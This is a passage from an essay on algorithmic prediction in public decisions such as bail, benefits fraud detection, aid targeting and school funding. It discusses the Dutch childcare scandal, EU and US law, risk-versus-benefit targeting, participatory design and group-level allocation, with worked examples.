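The objection to deciding about people by prediction is strongest when a forecast leads to a penalty. A defendant jailed because of a forecast loses their freedom over something they haven't done, whether the forecast comes from a score or a judge's hunch. If it is wrong to jail people for what they might do, then preventive detention is itself wrong, and removing the score will not fix it. A narrower demand is that a score should rely mostly on the defendant's own conduct. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) largely meets this by using convictions and missed hearings, while the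 COMPAS questionnaire includes a question about friends' arrests, which the defendant may have had no part in.

### The algorithm's part in the childcare benefits scandal

Wang and colleagues use the Dutch childcare benefits scandal as their main example of a system that people could not contest, and write that an algorithm wrongly accused 30,000 parents. Official documents suggest that the algorithm played a real but more limited part.

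The Dutch House of Representatives' inquiry report *Unprecedented injustice* (2020) describes how the childcare allowance system worked. The tax authority paid parents first and checked their claims later, sometimes after five years. If it found an error, it could cancel the entire allowance. For example, a parent who had received 12,000 euros and failed to pay 300 euros of their own share of the childcare costs could owe the full 12,000. If officials suspected gross negligence, they refused a personal repayment plan and demanded the money in 24 equal monthly instalments, which would be 500 euros each in this example. Parents who couldn't pay risked losing their cars and homes.

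The law had no hardship clause. The Council of State, which advises on legislation, had recommended one in 2004, but the cabinet thought that the benefits office should operate like a machine and that exceptions would get in the way. The courts upheld the "all or nothing" approach until October 2019. The tax authority also stopped payments to whole groups of parents whose childcare providers it suspected of fraud, before investigating the individual families. The inquiry traces these practices to the years before the authority adopted its risk model in 2013.

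That model learned from correct and incorrect applications and used several dozen indicators to select suspicious ones, which staff then checked by hand. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a larger role for the model, stating that officials investigated the parents it selected and suspended their benefits. One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, found this discriminatory in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. It reached the same conclusion about the use of nationality in investigations of organised fraud, so the discrimination was not confined to the model. In November 2021 it imposed fines totalling 2.75 million euros (*Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, 2021).

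Parliament had excluded blacklists and risk profiles based on nationality from the inquiry's remit, so we can't tell from the inquiry how much harm the model caused. But the documents do show that the model influenced whom staff checked, while laws, officials and judges made the penalties for small errors ruinous and appeals nearly impossible to win. A less biased model would have spread the same penalties more evenly. A hearing that could reduce the repayment would have protected families whether a model or an official had selected them.

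The case also doesn't quite fit Wang and colleagues' definition of predictive optimization, because whether an application contains an error is a fact about the present, even if nobody has checked it yet.

### What would replace the prediction?

In *What is the Bureaucratic Counterfactual?*, Johnson and Zhang (2022) ask how an agency would choose whom to help without an algorithm. In American social policy, the answer is usually categorical prioritization, in which officials choose categories such as age and income and give priority to people who fall into them. Johnson and Zhang study housing vouchers and school funding, and compare categories with algorithms on three points: whether the agency has formally stated what the priority is for, how strongly power influences who gets priority, and whether people choose the rules by hand or derive them from data.

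According to Liu and colleagues' summary of the housing findings, priority categories reflect a loose mix of older ideas about the "deserving poor", ties to the local area, and health needs. Suppose a housing office puts veterans with incomes below $20,000 first. A single veteran with an income of $19,900 would come before a non-veteran with an income of $5,000 and three children. A model that predicted homelessness might reverse that order. Johnson and Zhang conclude that researchers have paid too little attention to the drawbacks of categories and to the potential of algorithms to narrow inequalities.

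Wang and colleagues call this analysis insightful but doubt that the faults are inevitable. An agency could test its categories, and simple point formulas often predict about as well as machine learning. They also suggest lotteries among people who meet a minimum standard, though perhaps not for bail, where equal treatment matters more. But an agency that fits a point formula to past outcomes is still deciding by prediction, and the main gain is that people can read the formula and argue about it.

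Officials may also favor a category of people for reasons unrelated to prediction. A council may put veterans first for housing because it thinks the country owes them something. A better estimate of who will become homeless would not refute that argument, though it would show how many people in greater need have to wait because veterans come first.

Without a score, bail decisions would usually be left to the judge's discretion. Some supporters of prediction wanted to free more people, as Burgess did with parole. New Jersey adopted its risk assessment amid efforts to rely less on cash bail, and the New York simulation suggested that the city could jail far fewer defendants without more missed hearings. If courts could achieve even part of that reduction, a strict presumption against scores would keep some people in jail who could safely go home.

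California's voters nevertheless rejected a similar proposal, Proposition 25, after campaigners warned that the scores might be inaccurate and biased. Courts could take both concerns seriously by releasing defendants with low scores automatically, but requiring a hearing and other evidence before detaining anyone with a high score. Defendants with high scores would still be at a disadvantage if judges treated the score as proof of danger.

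### The law in the European Union

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that assess a person's risk of committing a criminal offence "based solely on" profiling or on assessing personality traits and characteristics. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate things such as someone's behaviour, reliability or economic situation. The Act's explanation for the ban, in Recital 42, is that people should "always be judged on their actual behaviour". The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the crime.

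Much therefore depends on the word "solely". The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* state that other elements in an assessment must be "real, substantial and meaningful", so a police force can't escape the ban by adding a token fact. Under the guidelines, it would normally be illegal for a tax authority to use a tool that looks for possible criminals by dual nationality, place of birth and number of children. A police tool that raises a child's risk score because a sibling or friend has a high one would probably be illegal too. *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, points out that the guidelines are not binding.

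It would be hard to tell whether the ban covers a European version of the PSA. The guidelines include pretrial detention among the uses the ban can cover. The PSA uses verifiable facts such as convictions and missed hearings, but the ban's explicit exception is for assessing whether someone was involved in a crime, and the PSA predicts what they will do next. The guidelines say other cases must be assessed individually.

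The Act separately bans some forms of social scoring. In one example from the guidelines, which closely resembles the Dutch scandal, a tax authority uses low income and dual nationality to profile parents for benefit fraud, then stops their payments and demands the money back. Under the guidelines, when regulators check a scoring system, its provider and user must show that the practice is legitimate and justified. This burden of proof is much like the one Wang and colleagues propose.

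Crime prediction tools that law enforcement may still use count as high-risk, so they are subject to duties such as human oversight. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 and gave public authorities until August 2030 to adapt older systems. It did not change the ban on crime prediction. About a year after the guidelines appeared, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no regulator had announced action under any of the Act's bans.

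The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers a wider range of decisions. TLT's *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22* explains that Article 22 prohibits wholly automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law allows it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it only produced scores and that banks made the decisions. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) disagreed. According to Boardman's *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, producing the score is itself an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it. An agency therefore can't avoid Article 22 by leaving the final decision to someone who almost always follows the score.

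In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that people refused a contract after an automated credit check are entitled to an explanation. The case concerned a woman whom a mobile phone company had refused a contract costing 10 euros a month, although her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). heise's *ECJ*, a German news report, adds that the explanation must let people understand which of their data the system used and how. This helps someone find an error in their data, but it doesn't entitle them to a better rule for making the decision.

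National authorities have begun to apply these rulings. *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* (datenschutz notizen) reports that in September 2025 Austria's data protection authority prohibited the credit agency KSV1870 from scoring a consumer for automated decisions without that person's consent.

### The United States after Loomis

The best-known American ruling is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. A judge had referred to Eric Loomis's high COMPAS risk scores when sending him to prison. Loomis argued that he could not check the company's secret formula, that a score based on group data denied him an individual sentence, and that the tool improperly took his sex into account.

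The court rejected all three arguments and let judges consider the scores, but not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Judges must also give other reasons that support the sentence, and reports containing scores must warn them that the formula is secret and that the scores describe groups. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, so the ruling binds only Wisconsin's courts. The limits on using scores are hard to enforce, because a judge who has seen a high score can nearly always find other reasons for a long sentence, and an appeal court can't tell whether the score or those reasons came first.

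Administrative law offers another way to challenge predictive tools. Tech Policy Press' *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* argues that software can determine outcomes across many cases without the public notice and comment that American law requires for rules. In some circumstances, an agency might have to publish its design choices and take public comments before staff could use the tool.

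## What else could the model estimate?

An agency required to publish its design choices for comment would have to explain why its model estimates one quantity rather than another. Most tools that allocate help estimate the risk of a bad outcome, or at best the risk a person would face without help. An agency could instead use much the same records to estimate how much difference the help would make.

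### Benefit instead of risk

Let Y = 1 now stand for a good outcome, such as filing a form on time. The benefit of help for people with record X is then the effect defined earlier, $\tau(X) = E[Y(1) - Y(0) \mid X]$.

An agency that targets by risk starts with the people with the lowest E[Y(0) | X], the chance of a good outcome without help, while one that targets by benefit starts with those with the highest τ(X).

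In an invented example, a college can remind 100 of its 300 students to apply for financial aid. A reminder multiplies each student's odds of applying on time by 1.5, where the odds are the chance of applying on time divided by the chance of not doing so.

| Group of 100 students | File without a reminder | File with a reminder | Extra forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least likely to file | 10 | 14 | 4 |
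| In the middle | 50 | 60 | 10 |
| Most likely to file | 80 | 86 | 6 |

The students at highest risk gain the least, perhaps because many of them need more than a text message. The college gets 4 extra forms if it ranks students by risk and 10 if it ranks them by benefit.

As in the bail example, the two rankings agree when the intervention always works. Manski gives the example of a treatment that prevents a disease in everyone who takes it.

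Benefits are much harder to estimate than risks. In a randomised trial, where T = 1 means that a person received help, the benefit is a difference between two averages:

$$\tau(x) = E[Y\mid T=1, X=x] - E[Y\mid T=0, X=x]$$

Suppose about half of all students file. With data on 100 students, the standard error of the filing rate is 5 percentage points. If half of the 100 received reminders, the standard error of the reminders' estimated effect is 10 points. For the difference in that effect between two equal subgroups, the standard error is 20 points, and getting it down to 5 would take 1,600 students.

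Without a trial, analysts need the same assumptions as for counterfactual risk, but for both potential outcomes. Sosa and Betancourt prove that more computing power cannot replace these assumptions. If two possible worlds would produce identical data but have different true answers, no method can be right in both, however much data it uses. This is why overlap matters. If an employment office sends every jobseeker with a certain record on a course, its data look the same whether or not the course helps.

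### Reminders for students

*Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) compared the two kinds of targeting using trials at the City University of New York with more than 53,000 community college students who had not yet renewed their applications for federal aid. In the 2017 trial, a random half of the 25,167 students received extra texts and emails, which raised the share who filed by the June deadline from 37 to 43 percent.

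The coin flips let us estimate how each targeting rule would have done, even though nobody ran the rules against each other. For any rule, some students happened to get what the rule would have given them, whether that was a reminder or no reminder. These students are a random half of the total, so their filing rate is a fair estimate of the rate under the rule. Athey and colleagues also built each rule on nine tenths of the students and tested it on the rest.

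The researchers estimated effects with a causal forest, a method that repeatedly splits people into groups that respond differently to a treatment and averages the results of thousands of such splits. The table shows the gain from reminding only half of a college's students, as a share of the gain from reminding all of them.

| Which half gets reminders | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|
| Students least likely to file | Less than a third |
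| A random half | A half |
| Students with the largest effects, from the causal forest | 68% |
| Students with the largest effects, from a simpler model | About 75% |

Targeting students by risk did worse than choosing them at random. The simpler model predicted each student's chance of filing without a reminder and assumed that a reminder changed everyone's odds by the same factor, as in the invented example. It did better than the causal forest because the differences in effect were modest and the forest's estimates of them were noisy, but it would do badly where its assumption is wrong.

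Starting with the students *most* likely to file also worked well, but before the trial a college could not have known that this was a better guess than starting with the least likely. These results have limited practical importance for reminders, which are cheap and did not seem to discourage anyone, so a college could send them to everybody. They matter more for help that is scarce.

### Cash for the poorest

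Cash transfers reached 1.36 billion people in 2020, according to *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026). Many programmes choose recipients with a proxy means test, a simple model that estimates how poor a household is from facts such as its size and what it owns. In *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (2022), Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues asked whether the poorest households also gain the most from transfers.

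They used a trial in rural Kenya in which the charity GiveDirectly gave about $1,000, three quarters of a typical household's yearly spending, to each household with a thatched roof in randomly chosen villages. From 16 facts about each of 4,749 households, they predicted how well off it would be without the money and how much the money would help. They then compared two overlapping groups, the most deprived half of the households and the half that would gain most.

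Without the cash, people in the most deprived half consumed 45 percent less than people in the half that gained most. But the cash raised household consumption 64 percent more in the half that gained most. Assets and income showed a similar but smaller conflict.

To choose between the two halves, a government has to decide how much more an extra dollar is worth to a poor household than to a richer one. Haushofer and colleagues write the value of giving cash to a household as

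$$W(Y(0)+\tau) - W(Y(0))$$

where W is a curve that flattens as people become better off. Suppose one family lives on 100 dollars a month and would gain 20, while another lives on 200 and would gain 35. If every dollar counts the same, the second family should get the cash. If W is the logarithm, so that equal percentage gains count equally, the first family should, because 20 percent is more than 17.5 percent.

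Haushofer and colleagues use a gamble to describe how flat the curve is. Someone who values every dollar equally would swap an even chance of 0 or 100 dollars for a certain 50. The less a person would accept in place of the gamble, the more the first dollars matter to them compared with later ones. For consumption, giving cash to the most deprived half was the better policy only if this sum was below about 36 dollars. Laboratory experiments in Nairobi imply a sum of about 49 dollars. Even at 33 dollars, a planner free to choose any households would have picked 41 to 64 percent of recipients from outside the most deprived half, depending on the outcome measured. Haushofer and colleagues concluded in their 2025 study that targeting only by deprivation is unattractive in this setting unless the planner's preferences are "extremely redistributive".

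The result depends heavily on the method. Ordinary regression, used instead of a causal forest, predicted more than twice the benefit that the chosen households actually got. The researchers also had to consider money that recipients spent in their neighbours' shops, because the programme raised local economic activity by about 2.5 times the amount transferred. They found no strong evidence that this extra activity helped some kinds of household more than others, but their tests were indirect.

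### Why benefit targeting can pass over the worst-off

The Kenyan households that gained most had more working-age adults. The most deprived households more often had a very young or very old head. An elderly widow may have nobody who can run a shop or work a larger field, which may be partly why she is poor. Haushofer and colleagues warn that groups facing discrimination may also gain less from cash, so targeting by benefit could widen the inequalities that hold them back. They suggest that such households may need longer or different help, which a ranking for a single programme can't reveal.

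There can also be moral reasons to help the people in greatest need even if others would gain more, as Liu and colleagues accept. They object only when an agency presents such a choice as efficient without checking that it is. For example, an American programme requires unemployed people to attend job services if they have a high predicted risk of using up their benefits. A study in Kentucky found that this predicted risk was only weakly related to how much the services helped.

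Risk and benefit do not always conflict. Liu and colleagues studied Cook County, Illinois, which for a time used PSA scores to recommend supervised release. They estimate that supervision prevented slightly more missed hearings among higher-risk defendants, so within each racial group, risk was a reasonable guide to who would benefit. But the estimated effects were larger on average for white defendants than for Black and Hispanic ones. A county that ranked everyone by benefit would therefore supervise more white defendants. Whether that would favour or burden them depends on the programme, since supervision can mean seeing a counsellor or wearing an ankle monitor.

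### From score to decision to outcome

An estimate of benefit makes no difference if nobody acts on it. In 2005 the Swiss government tested a tool that predicted how many months of stable work each jobseeker would have in the next year after each of several programmes, or after none. Behncke, Frölich and Lechner gave a random half of the caseworkers in the participating offices access to these predictions, but left them free to choose any programme (*Targeting Labour Market Programmes*, 2009).

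Caseworkers with access to the tool looked at its predictions for only 37 percent of their clients. The tool's top-ranked programme matched the one the jobseeker was assigned in 12 percent of cases. The match was also 12 percent for the other caseworkers' clients, whose predictions the researchers had calculated but not shown to anyone. The tool had no detectable influence on the choice of programme.

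Behncke and colleagues suspect that caseworkers either ignored the tool or trusted their own experience too much, and they recommend giving staff incentives to follow it. But the caseworkers may also have had a different goal, since in a separate survey about 40 percent of Swiss caseworkers said their main goal for low-skilled clients was to improve the client's personal situation, and only 25 percent said it was a quick return to work. The trial can't show whether the recommendations were good, because so few people followed them. A Michigan pilot that compared targeted referrals to job services with random ones is more encouraging. Behncke and colleagues report that targeting improved employment at a reasonable cost.

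Liu and colleagues want designers to treat this whole sequence, from prediction through human decision to outcome, as the standard form of the problem. The gain from such a description is easy to see in symbols. Let $D_{\text{shown}}$ be 1 if an official who sees the score would help a person and 0 if not, and let $D_{\text{hidden}}$ be the same official's decision without the score. A person's outcome is Y(0) plus, if they receive help, the effect of that help. If the score affects people only through the decision, the average effect of the tool is

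$$E\big[(D_{\text{shown}} - D_{\text{hidden}})\,(Y(1)-Y(0))\big]$$

Suppose caseworkers see scores for 1,000 jobseekers. As a result, they give a course to 20 people they would otherwise have passed over and withhold it from 20 who would otherwise have received it. If the course raises the chance of finding work by 15 percentage points for the first 20 and by 5 points for the second 20, using the scores adds three jobs and loses one. The scores make no difference to the remaining 960 people, however accurate the predictions are.

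To estimate the total effect, an agency can randomly choose which officials see scores. Randomising officials is usually better than randomising cases. Behncke and colleagues randomised caseworkers because they feared that a caseworker who saw predictions for some clients would apply what they learned to the rest, which would blur the comparison. Even so, 2,263 of their roughly 35,000 jobseekers moved between the two groups when their caseworker changed.

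A trial of this kind shows whether the tool helps. To learn whom the programme helps, the agency also needs to assign the programme partly at random, such as by a lottery for scarce places. It should record whether anyone opened the score, what the official decided, whether the person received the help, and what happened to everyone afterwards, including those it turned away. The Swiss researchers logged every time a caseworker opened a prediction, so they know that the process broke down before the tool could affect anyone's employment.

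These records also help an agency notice when a model is out of date. If a court starts offering services that help defendants attend hearings, a model trained on older cases will overestimate their risk of missing one. Liu and colleagues borrow the name "zombie predictions" for such forecasts.

The evidence for this approach is mostly cases like these, where looking only at accuracy would have missed the problem. The approach is also expensive. A small county may not have enough cases for a trial, and a trial run elsewhere may not apply to its judges and services. Even a perfect trial of a school's warning system would measure graduation only if someone had decided that graduation was the goal.

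### Training for the decision

Designers usually fit the most accurate model they can and then choose a cut-off. Decision-aware learning reverses the order, by choosing the model whose forecasts lead to the best decisions:

$$f^* = \arg\min_f\; E\big[\ell(\delta_f(X),\,Y)\big]$$

Here $\delta_f(X)$ is the decision that would be best if model f's forecasts were true, and ℓ is the loss from that decision once the real outcome is known. If a model's forecasts equal the true probabilities, this adds nothing. It can help because real models make errors, and some errors do more harm than others.

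A hypothetical city has three groups of 100 restaurants, in which 10, 40 and 90 percent have a serious hygiene problem. Inspecting a restaurant costs 3 units and finding a problem is worth 10, so an inspection is worthwhile when the risk is above 30 percent. The city wants a simple rule that gives only two forecasts, so two of the groups have to share one.

| Model | Forecasts for the three groups | Mean squared error | Groups inspected | Net value |
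|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 25%, 25%, 90% | 0.155 | Third | 600 |
| Best for the decision | 10%, 65%, 65% | 0.182 | Second and third | 700 |

The most accurate model merges the first two groups, because their risks are closest. But the cut-off lies between those risks, so inspectors miss the second group. The other model makes larger errors, but only where they don't affect the decision.

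This advantage holds only while the stated costs stay the same. If the cost of a visit rises to 5 units, the cut-off becomes 50 percent, and the city should inspect only the third group. With the accurate model, the city would do so, and the model would be worth 400 units. With the less accurate model, the city would also inspect the second group, and the model would be worth 300. The less accurate model's forecast of 65 percent would also mislead anyone who used it for a different purpose, such as warning customers. A model that could give three forecasts would avoid the conflict.

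Designers can use this method only if they can calculate the loss from every possible decision in every past case. The city would need to know the condition of restaurants that inspectors did not visit, perhaps from a year of random visits. If the decision changes the outcome, as with a training course, the designers have to go back to estimating effects. Liu and colleagues give the examples of routing and supply chains, where a firm can calculate how much time or money each mistake wastes. A court would first have to assign a numerical loss to a week in jail, and different judges might choose very different numbers.

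### Using several targets

When people disagree about which outcome to predict, an agency can train a model for each defensible target and compare the results. Researchers call it multi-target multiplicity when reasonable targets lead to different decisions about the same people, as they did with the hospital algorithm's choice between cost and illness.

In a smaller, invented case, a clinic has two places in a care programme and ranks five patients by three predictions.

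| Patient | Rank by cost | Rank by chronic conditions | Rank by emergency visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 3 |

Patient A gets a place under every target, and E gets one under none. The other place goes to B, C or D, depending on the target. The clinic could combine the three rankings, but it would still have to choose how to weight them. If it adds up the ranks, D gets the place. If it counts the chronic conditions ranking three times, C gets it.

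In the Kenyan study, the predicted effects of cash on consumption, assets and income were strongly correlated, at between 0.65 and 0.79, so a government would help many of the same households whichever of these outcomes it chose. The results for food depended on the measure. On an index of food security, based on questions such as how often family members had skipped meals, the most deprived half gained as much as the half selected for the largest gains. On total household spending on food, the half selected for the largest gains benefited about twice as much. Haushofer and colleagues attribute the difference to household size. Every family received the same sum, so the gain for each person was smaller in large families, and the index seems to measure something closer to food per person. They consider the household total more appropriate, but a government that cares about each child's meals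 might prefer the index.

Agreement between targets is reassuring only if their errors have different sources. Arrests, charges and convictions may rank defendants similarly because all three depend on where police patrol. An agency could also try ten targets and publish only the one that favours the people it already wanted to help, so it should list the targets before it sees the rankings and report all the results.

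## Who should define the task, and about whom?

Even when the possible targets are listed in advance, someone has to choose them, and managers, analysts and engineers usually do. In *Participatory Problem Formulation for Fairer Machine Learning Through Community Based System Dynamics*, Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2020) argue that the people who formulate the problem often have little experience of the lives their tool will affect, and that their data are snapshots that leave out feedback and delay.

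Martin and colleagues' main example is the hospital algorithm that used cost as a proxy for illness. They think African Americans who had dealt with the health system would probably have caught the mistake.

### Drawing the problem together

Their proposal is community-based system dynamics, a method in which the people affected by a problem draw a model of its causes and then help to simulate it. Using a simplified lending system as the example, the process runs roughly as follows:

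1. The group agrees on the problem and names the quantities involved, such as credit scores, loans, payments and defaults.
2. It connects them with arrows in a causal loop diagram. A plus sign means that two quantities move in the same direction if all else is equal, and a minus sign means that they move in opposite directions. Payments raise a group's average credit score and defaults lower it. A higher average brings the group more loans, and so more borrowers.
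3. The group redraws this as a stock-and-flow diagram. A stock is something that builds up or drains away, such as the number of borrowers. A flow is what fills or drains it, such as new loans or defaults per year. Small clouds mark the edge of the model. In the simple version, people who default disappear into a cloud and have no further effect.
4. Modellers add numbers and run a simulation. The group compares the results with what it knows, corrects the model, and tries out possible interventions.
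5. The group decides which interventions matter most, and the designers restate the machine-learning problem to fit.

The numbers in step 4 matter because the same arrows can produce opposite results. Suppose each repaid loan adds 10 points to a borrower's score and each default subtracts 120. If 95 of 100 new borrowers repay, the group gains 350 points, and its higher average score leads to more loans. If only 90 repay, the group loses 300 points, and the same lending makes it harder for later applicants to borrow.

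The drawing can also change the question. If residents explain that many defaults happen because wages arrive a week after the payment is due, the lender might predict which due date suits each borrower as well as who will default. In the hospital case, an arrow from "access to care" to "spending" would have exposed the problem.

This goes further than the abstraction traps' advice to include social actors, because those actors help decide what the model contains. *Extending the Machine Learning Abstraction Boundary* (2020) adds that they should learn to "define and negotiate together what fairness means". But an arrow in the model represents somebody's belief about a cause, and residents may know things that analysts have missed and still be wrong about causes. The model therefore needs checking against data, no matter who draws it.

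### Does participation change the decision?

Martin and colleagues cite projects that used the method in child health, food supply, mental health and alcohol abuse. They report no machine-learning project in which the method changed a prediction target or stopped a tool. The better target for the hospital algorithm came from researchers and the manufacturer.

Amsterdam consulted welfare recipients about Smart Check, but then ran a live pilot against the advice of the recipients' council. Californians had more influence over the use of risk scores in bail decisions, because they could vote against it. Consultation is likely to be token if the people consulted can't change the target or refuse the tool, so an agency should say beforehand which decisions are still open and afterwards publish what changed.

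The people consulted may also disagree. Tenants and landlords may want different things from an eviction forecast, and so may two tenants. Abebe, Barocas and colleagues (2019), in *Roles for Computing in Social Change*, point out that participation concerns how people make rules and leaves open what the rules should be. A diagram can at least help locate the disagreement. Evidence may settle a dispute about whether late wages cause defaults, but somebody has to choose whether the lender should care more about profit or access to credit.

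Guerdan and colleagues know of only two software systems built to help teams choose a target, while most toolkits for data scientists start after someone has chosen one. The researchers also cite evidence that fairness toolkits were of limited use because their designers made them for technical staff working alone, when the work depended on cooperation across an organisation. Software for choosing targets could easily have the same problem.

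Testing the effect of participation directly would not be hard. An agency could give several teams the same goal and data, have half of them work with residents, and compare which targets the two groups choose and how many teams in each advise against building anything.

### Looking for causes instead of scoring defendants

Even when the target is well chosen, the prediction is still about the defendant, pupil or tenant. In a 1979 passage that Abebe and colleagues quote, the social scientist Donald Campbell wanted researchers to stop evaluating "students or welfare recipients" and evaluate policies instead.

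*Interventions over Predictions* (Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues, 2017) argues that the debate about bias and accuracy has distracted people from the purpose of risk assessment in criminal justice. Most risk assessment tools also guide treatment and supervision, but their designers choose features because they correlate with rearrest, and these correlations don't show what would prevent it.

In one of their examples, intensive policing leads to more rearrests and more resentment of the police. Suppose 100 people live in a heavily policed area, where 60 percent resent the police and 40 percent are rearrested, and another 100 live in a lightly policed area, where the figures are 20 and 10 percent. Within each area, people who resent the police are rearrested at the same rate as those who don't. Across both areas together, 32.5 percent of the resentful people are rearrested, compared with 20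 percent of the others. A tool would be right to use resentment to predict rearrest, but a course that eliminated resentment would not prevent any rearrests.

Prediction can also hide a cause that nearly everybody shares. If almost all defendants are poor, poverty will hardly help predict which of them reoffend, even if it is a major reason they offend.

Barabas and colleagues would still use machine learning, but to find patterns that suggest interventions. Researchers would then test these in randomised trials or, where that is impossible, by comparing similar people who received different treatment. They cite a Philadelphia trial of people on supervision who were at low risk of reoffending, in which they report that light supervision reduced new crime more than intensive supervision did. Movva (2021), in *Fairness Deconstructed*, similarly asks whether data science could study the root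 causes of marginalisation instead of producing risk scores.

This is a good research programme, but it doesn't replace everything a score does. The Philadelphia trial involved low-risk people, so somebody had to estimate risk before it began. A judge also has to decide right away whether to release a defendant. Barabas and colleagues answer that bail is an intervention too, and cite evidence that high bail increases later reoffending. That evidence is a reason to study release conditions, but the judge still has to choose among them for each defendant.

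Arrest data are a problem for this approach too. A programme that helped people move out of a heavily policed area might reduce rearrests without reducing crime. Trials are also uncommon. In a survey that Barabas and colleagues cite, only 16 percent of evaluations of American criminal justice programmes used randomised experiments.

### A risk score for judges

Anthropologists use the phrase "studying up" for research on people in power. The paper *Studying up* recommends that researchers on algorithmic fairness also study people in power, and uses pretrial risk assessment as its case study. Barabas, who co-wrote the paper, also contributed to a risk score that rates judges, which MIT Media Lab's *Judicial Risk Assessment* calls a "speculative project".

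Just as courts score defendants on their risk of "failure to appear", the project scored judges on their risk of "failure to adhere" to the US Constitution by setting bail that the defendant cannot afford, without due process. According to *The Judicial Risk Assessment Development Process*, the target variable was whether the defendant stayed in jail for more than 48 hours. In the jurisdiction concerned, a judge must set bail within 24 hours of arrest and review the decision if the defendant is still in jail 24 hours later.

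The team had obtained the court records for an earlier study of bail, which the state paused because it thought questions about judges' behaviour were too politically risky. The team later reused the data and searched the web for each judge's age, marital status and education, the sort of facts that courts collect about defendants but not judges. The team compared its best model's AUC of 0.79 with 0.66 for the PSA.

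That comparison is weak evidence about whether judges are more predictable than defendants, because the outcomes, the data and the time spans all differ. But the judges' score avoids one weakness of the PSA. Every bail decision is followed either by release or by a longer stay in jail, so the decision itself never causes an outcome to be missing.

But its target is a proxy with familiar faults. The label would count a three-day jail stay as a violation even if the person had a proper hearing or another county had asked for them to be held. A judge who handles more serious cases will look worse unless the court assigns cases at random. And if the score depends on whether a judge is married, the judge could object, as a defendant might, that marriage has nothing to do with their conduct.

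The project seems partly intended to provoke that objection. It also showed that court records can be used to examine officials as well as defendants, and that officials can cut off access in response. The bail studies that tracked what happened after judges' decisions are a better model for practical use. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, for example, could identify judges who made poor decisions when overriding an algorithm, without using the judges' marital status.

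### Choosing schools instead of pupils

An agency can also direct help to a school or neighbourhood, an option the Wisconsin researchers considered. *Allocation Requires Prediction Only if Inequality Is Low* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2024) uses a mathematical model to work out when this does better than choosing individuals. In the model, help raises each person's welfare by a fixed amount, up to a maximum, so people already near the maximum gain little. The agency has to pay for predictions to choose individuals, but to choose schools it needs only a statistic for each one, which the model treats as free.

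In the simplest version, everyone in a chosen school gets help. Let $\bar\rho$ be the average share of pupils who hardly need it. The shares in the M schools are evenly spaced between $\bar\rho(1-g)$ and $\bar\rho(1+g)$, so a larger g means more inequality between schools. If the budget B covers K schools and predictions cost p, choosing schools does at least as well as choosing individuals whenever

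$$\frac{p}{B}\;\ge\;\bar\rho\left(1-g\,\frac{M-K}{M-1}\right)$$

The left side is the share of the budget spent on predictions. The right side is the share that, if the agency chooses schools, goes to pupils who hardly need help. This waste is smaller when schools are more unequal, because the neediest schools then contain few such pupils, and it grows with the budget, because the agency has to move on to better-off schools.

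Take ten schools with 100 pupils each. Help costs 1,000 dollars per pupil, and 400 of the 1,000 pupils would gain nothing from it.

| Pupils who don't need help, by school | Places | Needy pupils reached by choosing schools | Price above which perfect predictions do worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% to 76% | 200 | 184 | 16,000 dollars |
| 31% to 49% | 200 | 136 | 64,000 dollars |
| 4% to 76% | 600 | 456 | 144,000 dollars |
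| 31% to 49% | 600 | 384 | 216,000 dollars |

The paper's title is therefore too strong. Even in the first row, perfect predictions would be worth buying for $10,000. Real predictions are worth less because they contain errors, but a state that already holds the records may be able to produce them cheaply.

Shirali and colleagues illustrate the result with school districts, using household income to represent welfare and assuming that predictions take a fifth of the budget. Choosing districts did better in greater Los Angeles and New York, while choosing individuals did better in Utah, where the districts were more alike. They also assume that local administrators can leave out the best-off 30 percent of pupils in each district, which means the administrators still have to judge individual pupils, but without a predicted score.

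*Who Pays the RENT?* (Mashiat, Fowler and Das, 2025) reaches the opposite conclusion for door-to-door visits to prevent evictions. It uses records on 26,770 residential properties in and around St. Louis, one of the most segregated cities in the United States. It compares two policies: visiting every property in the neighbourhoods with the most recent evictions, and visiting only properties that a model rated high-risk. Travel counts against the budget under both. One scenario for St. Louis County assumed that the budget covered three whole neighbourhoods and that each visit cut the chance of eviction by 30 percent. Visiting high-risk properties prevented an expected 67 evictions, compared with 12 for visiting whole neighbourhoods. Because the effect of a visit was assumed, these figures show how well each policy finds people at risk, not whether visits work.

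Mashiat and colleagues attribute the difference between the two studies partly to travel costs and partly to how widely risk is spread, even in a segregated city. The formula suggests a related reason: evictions are rare. If 90 percent of households don't need a visit, and neighbourhoods are evenly spaced around that average, the share that don't need one can range only from 80 to 100 percent in each neighbourhood. Even in the neighbourhood with the most need, at least four out of five visits would be wasted, so accurate predictions would be worth buying at almost any price below 80 percent of the budget. Choosing whole neighbourhoods makes more sense when need is common and concentrated.

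Defining the task about groups also makes sense when the help goes to a group. *Disaggregated Interventions to Reduce Inequality* (2021) models a hypothetical programme that would pay for calculus teachers in some of 490 New York City public schools. A teacher serves a whole class, so the agency needs to know how the money would affect each school, which it can't learn from a ranking of pupils.

### Rules, lotteries and help for everyone

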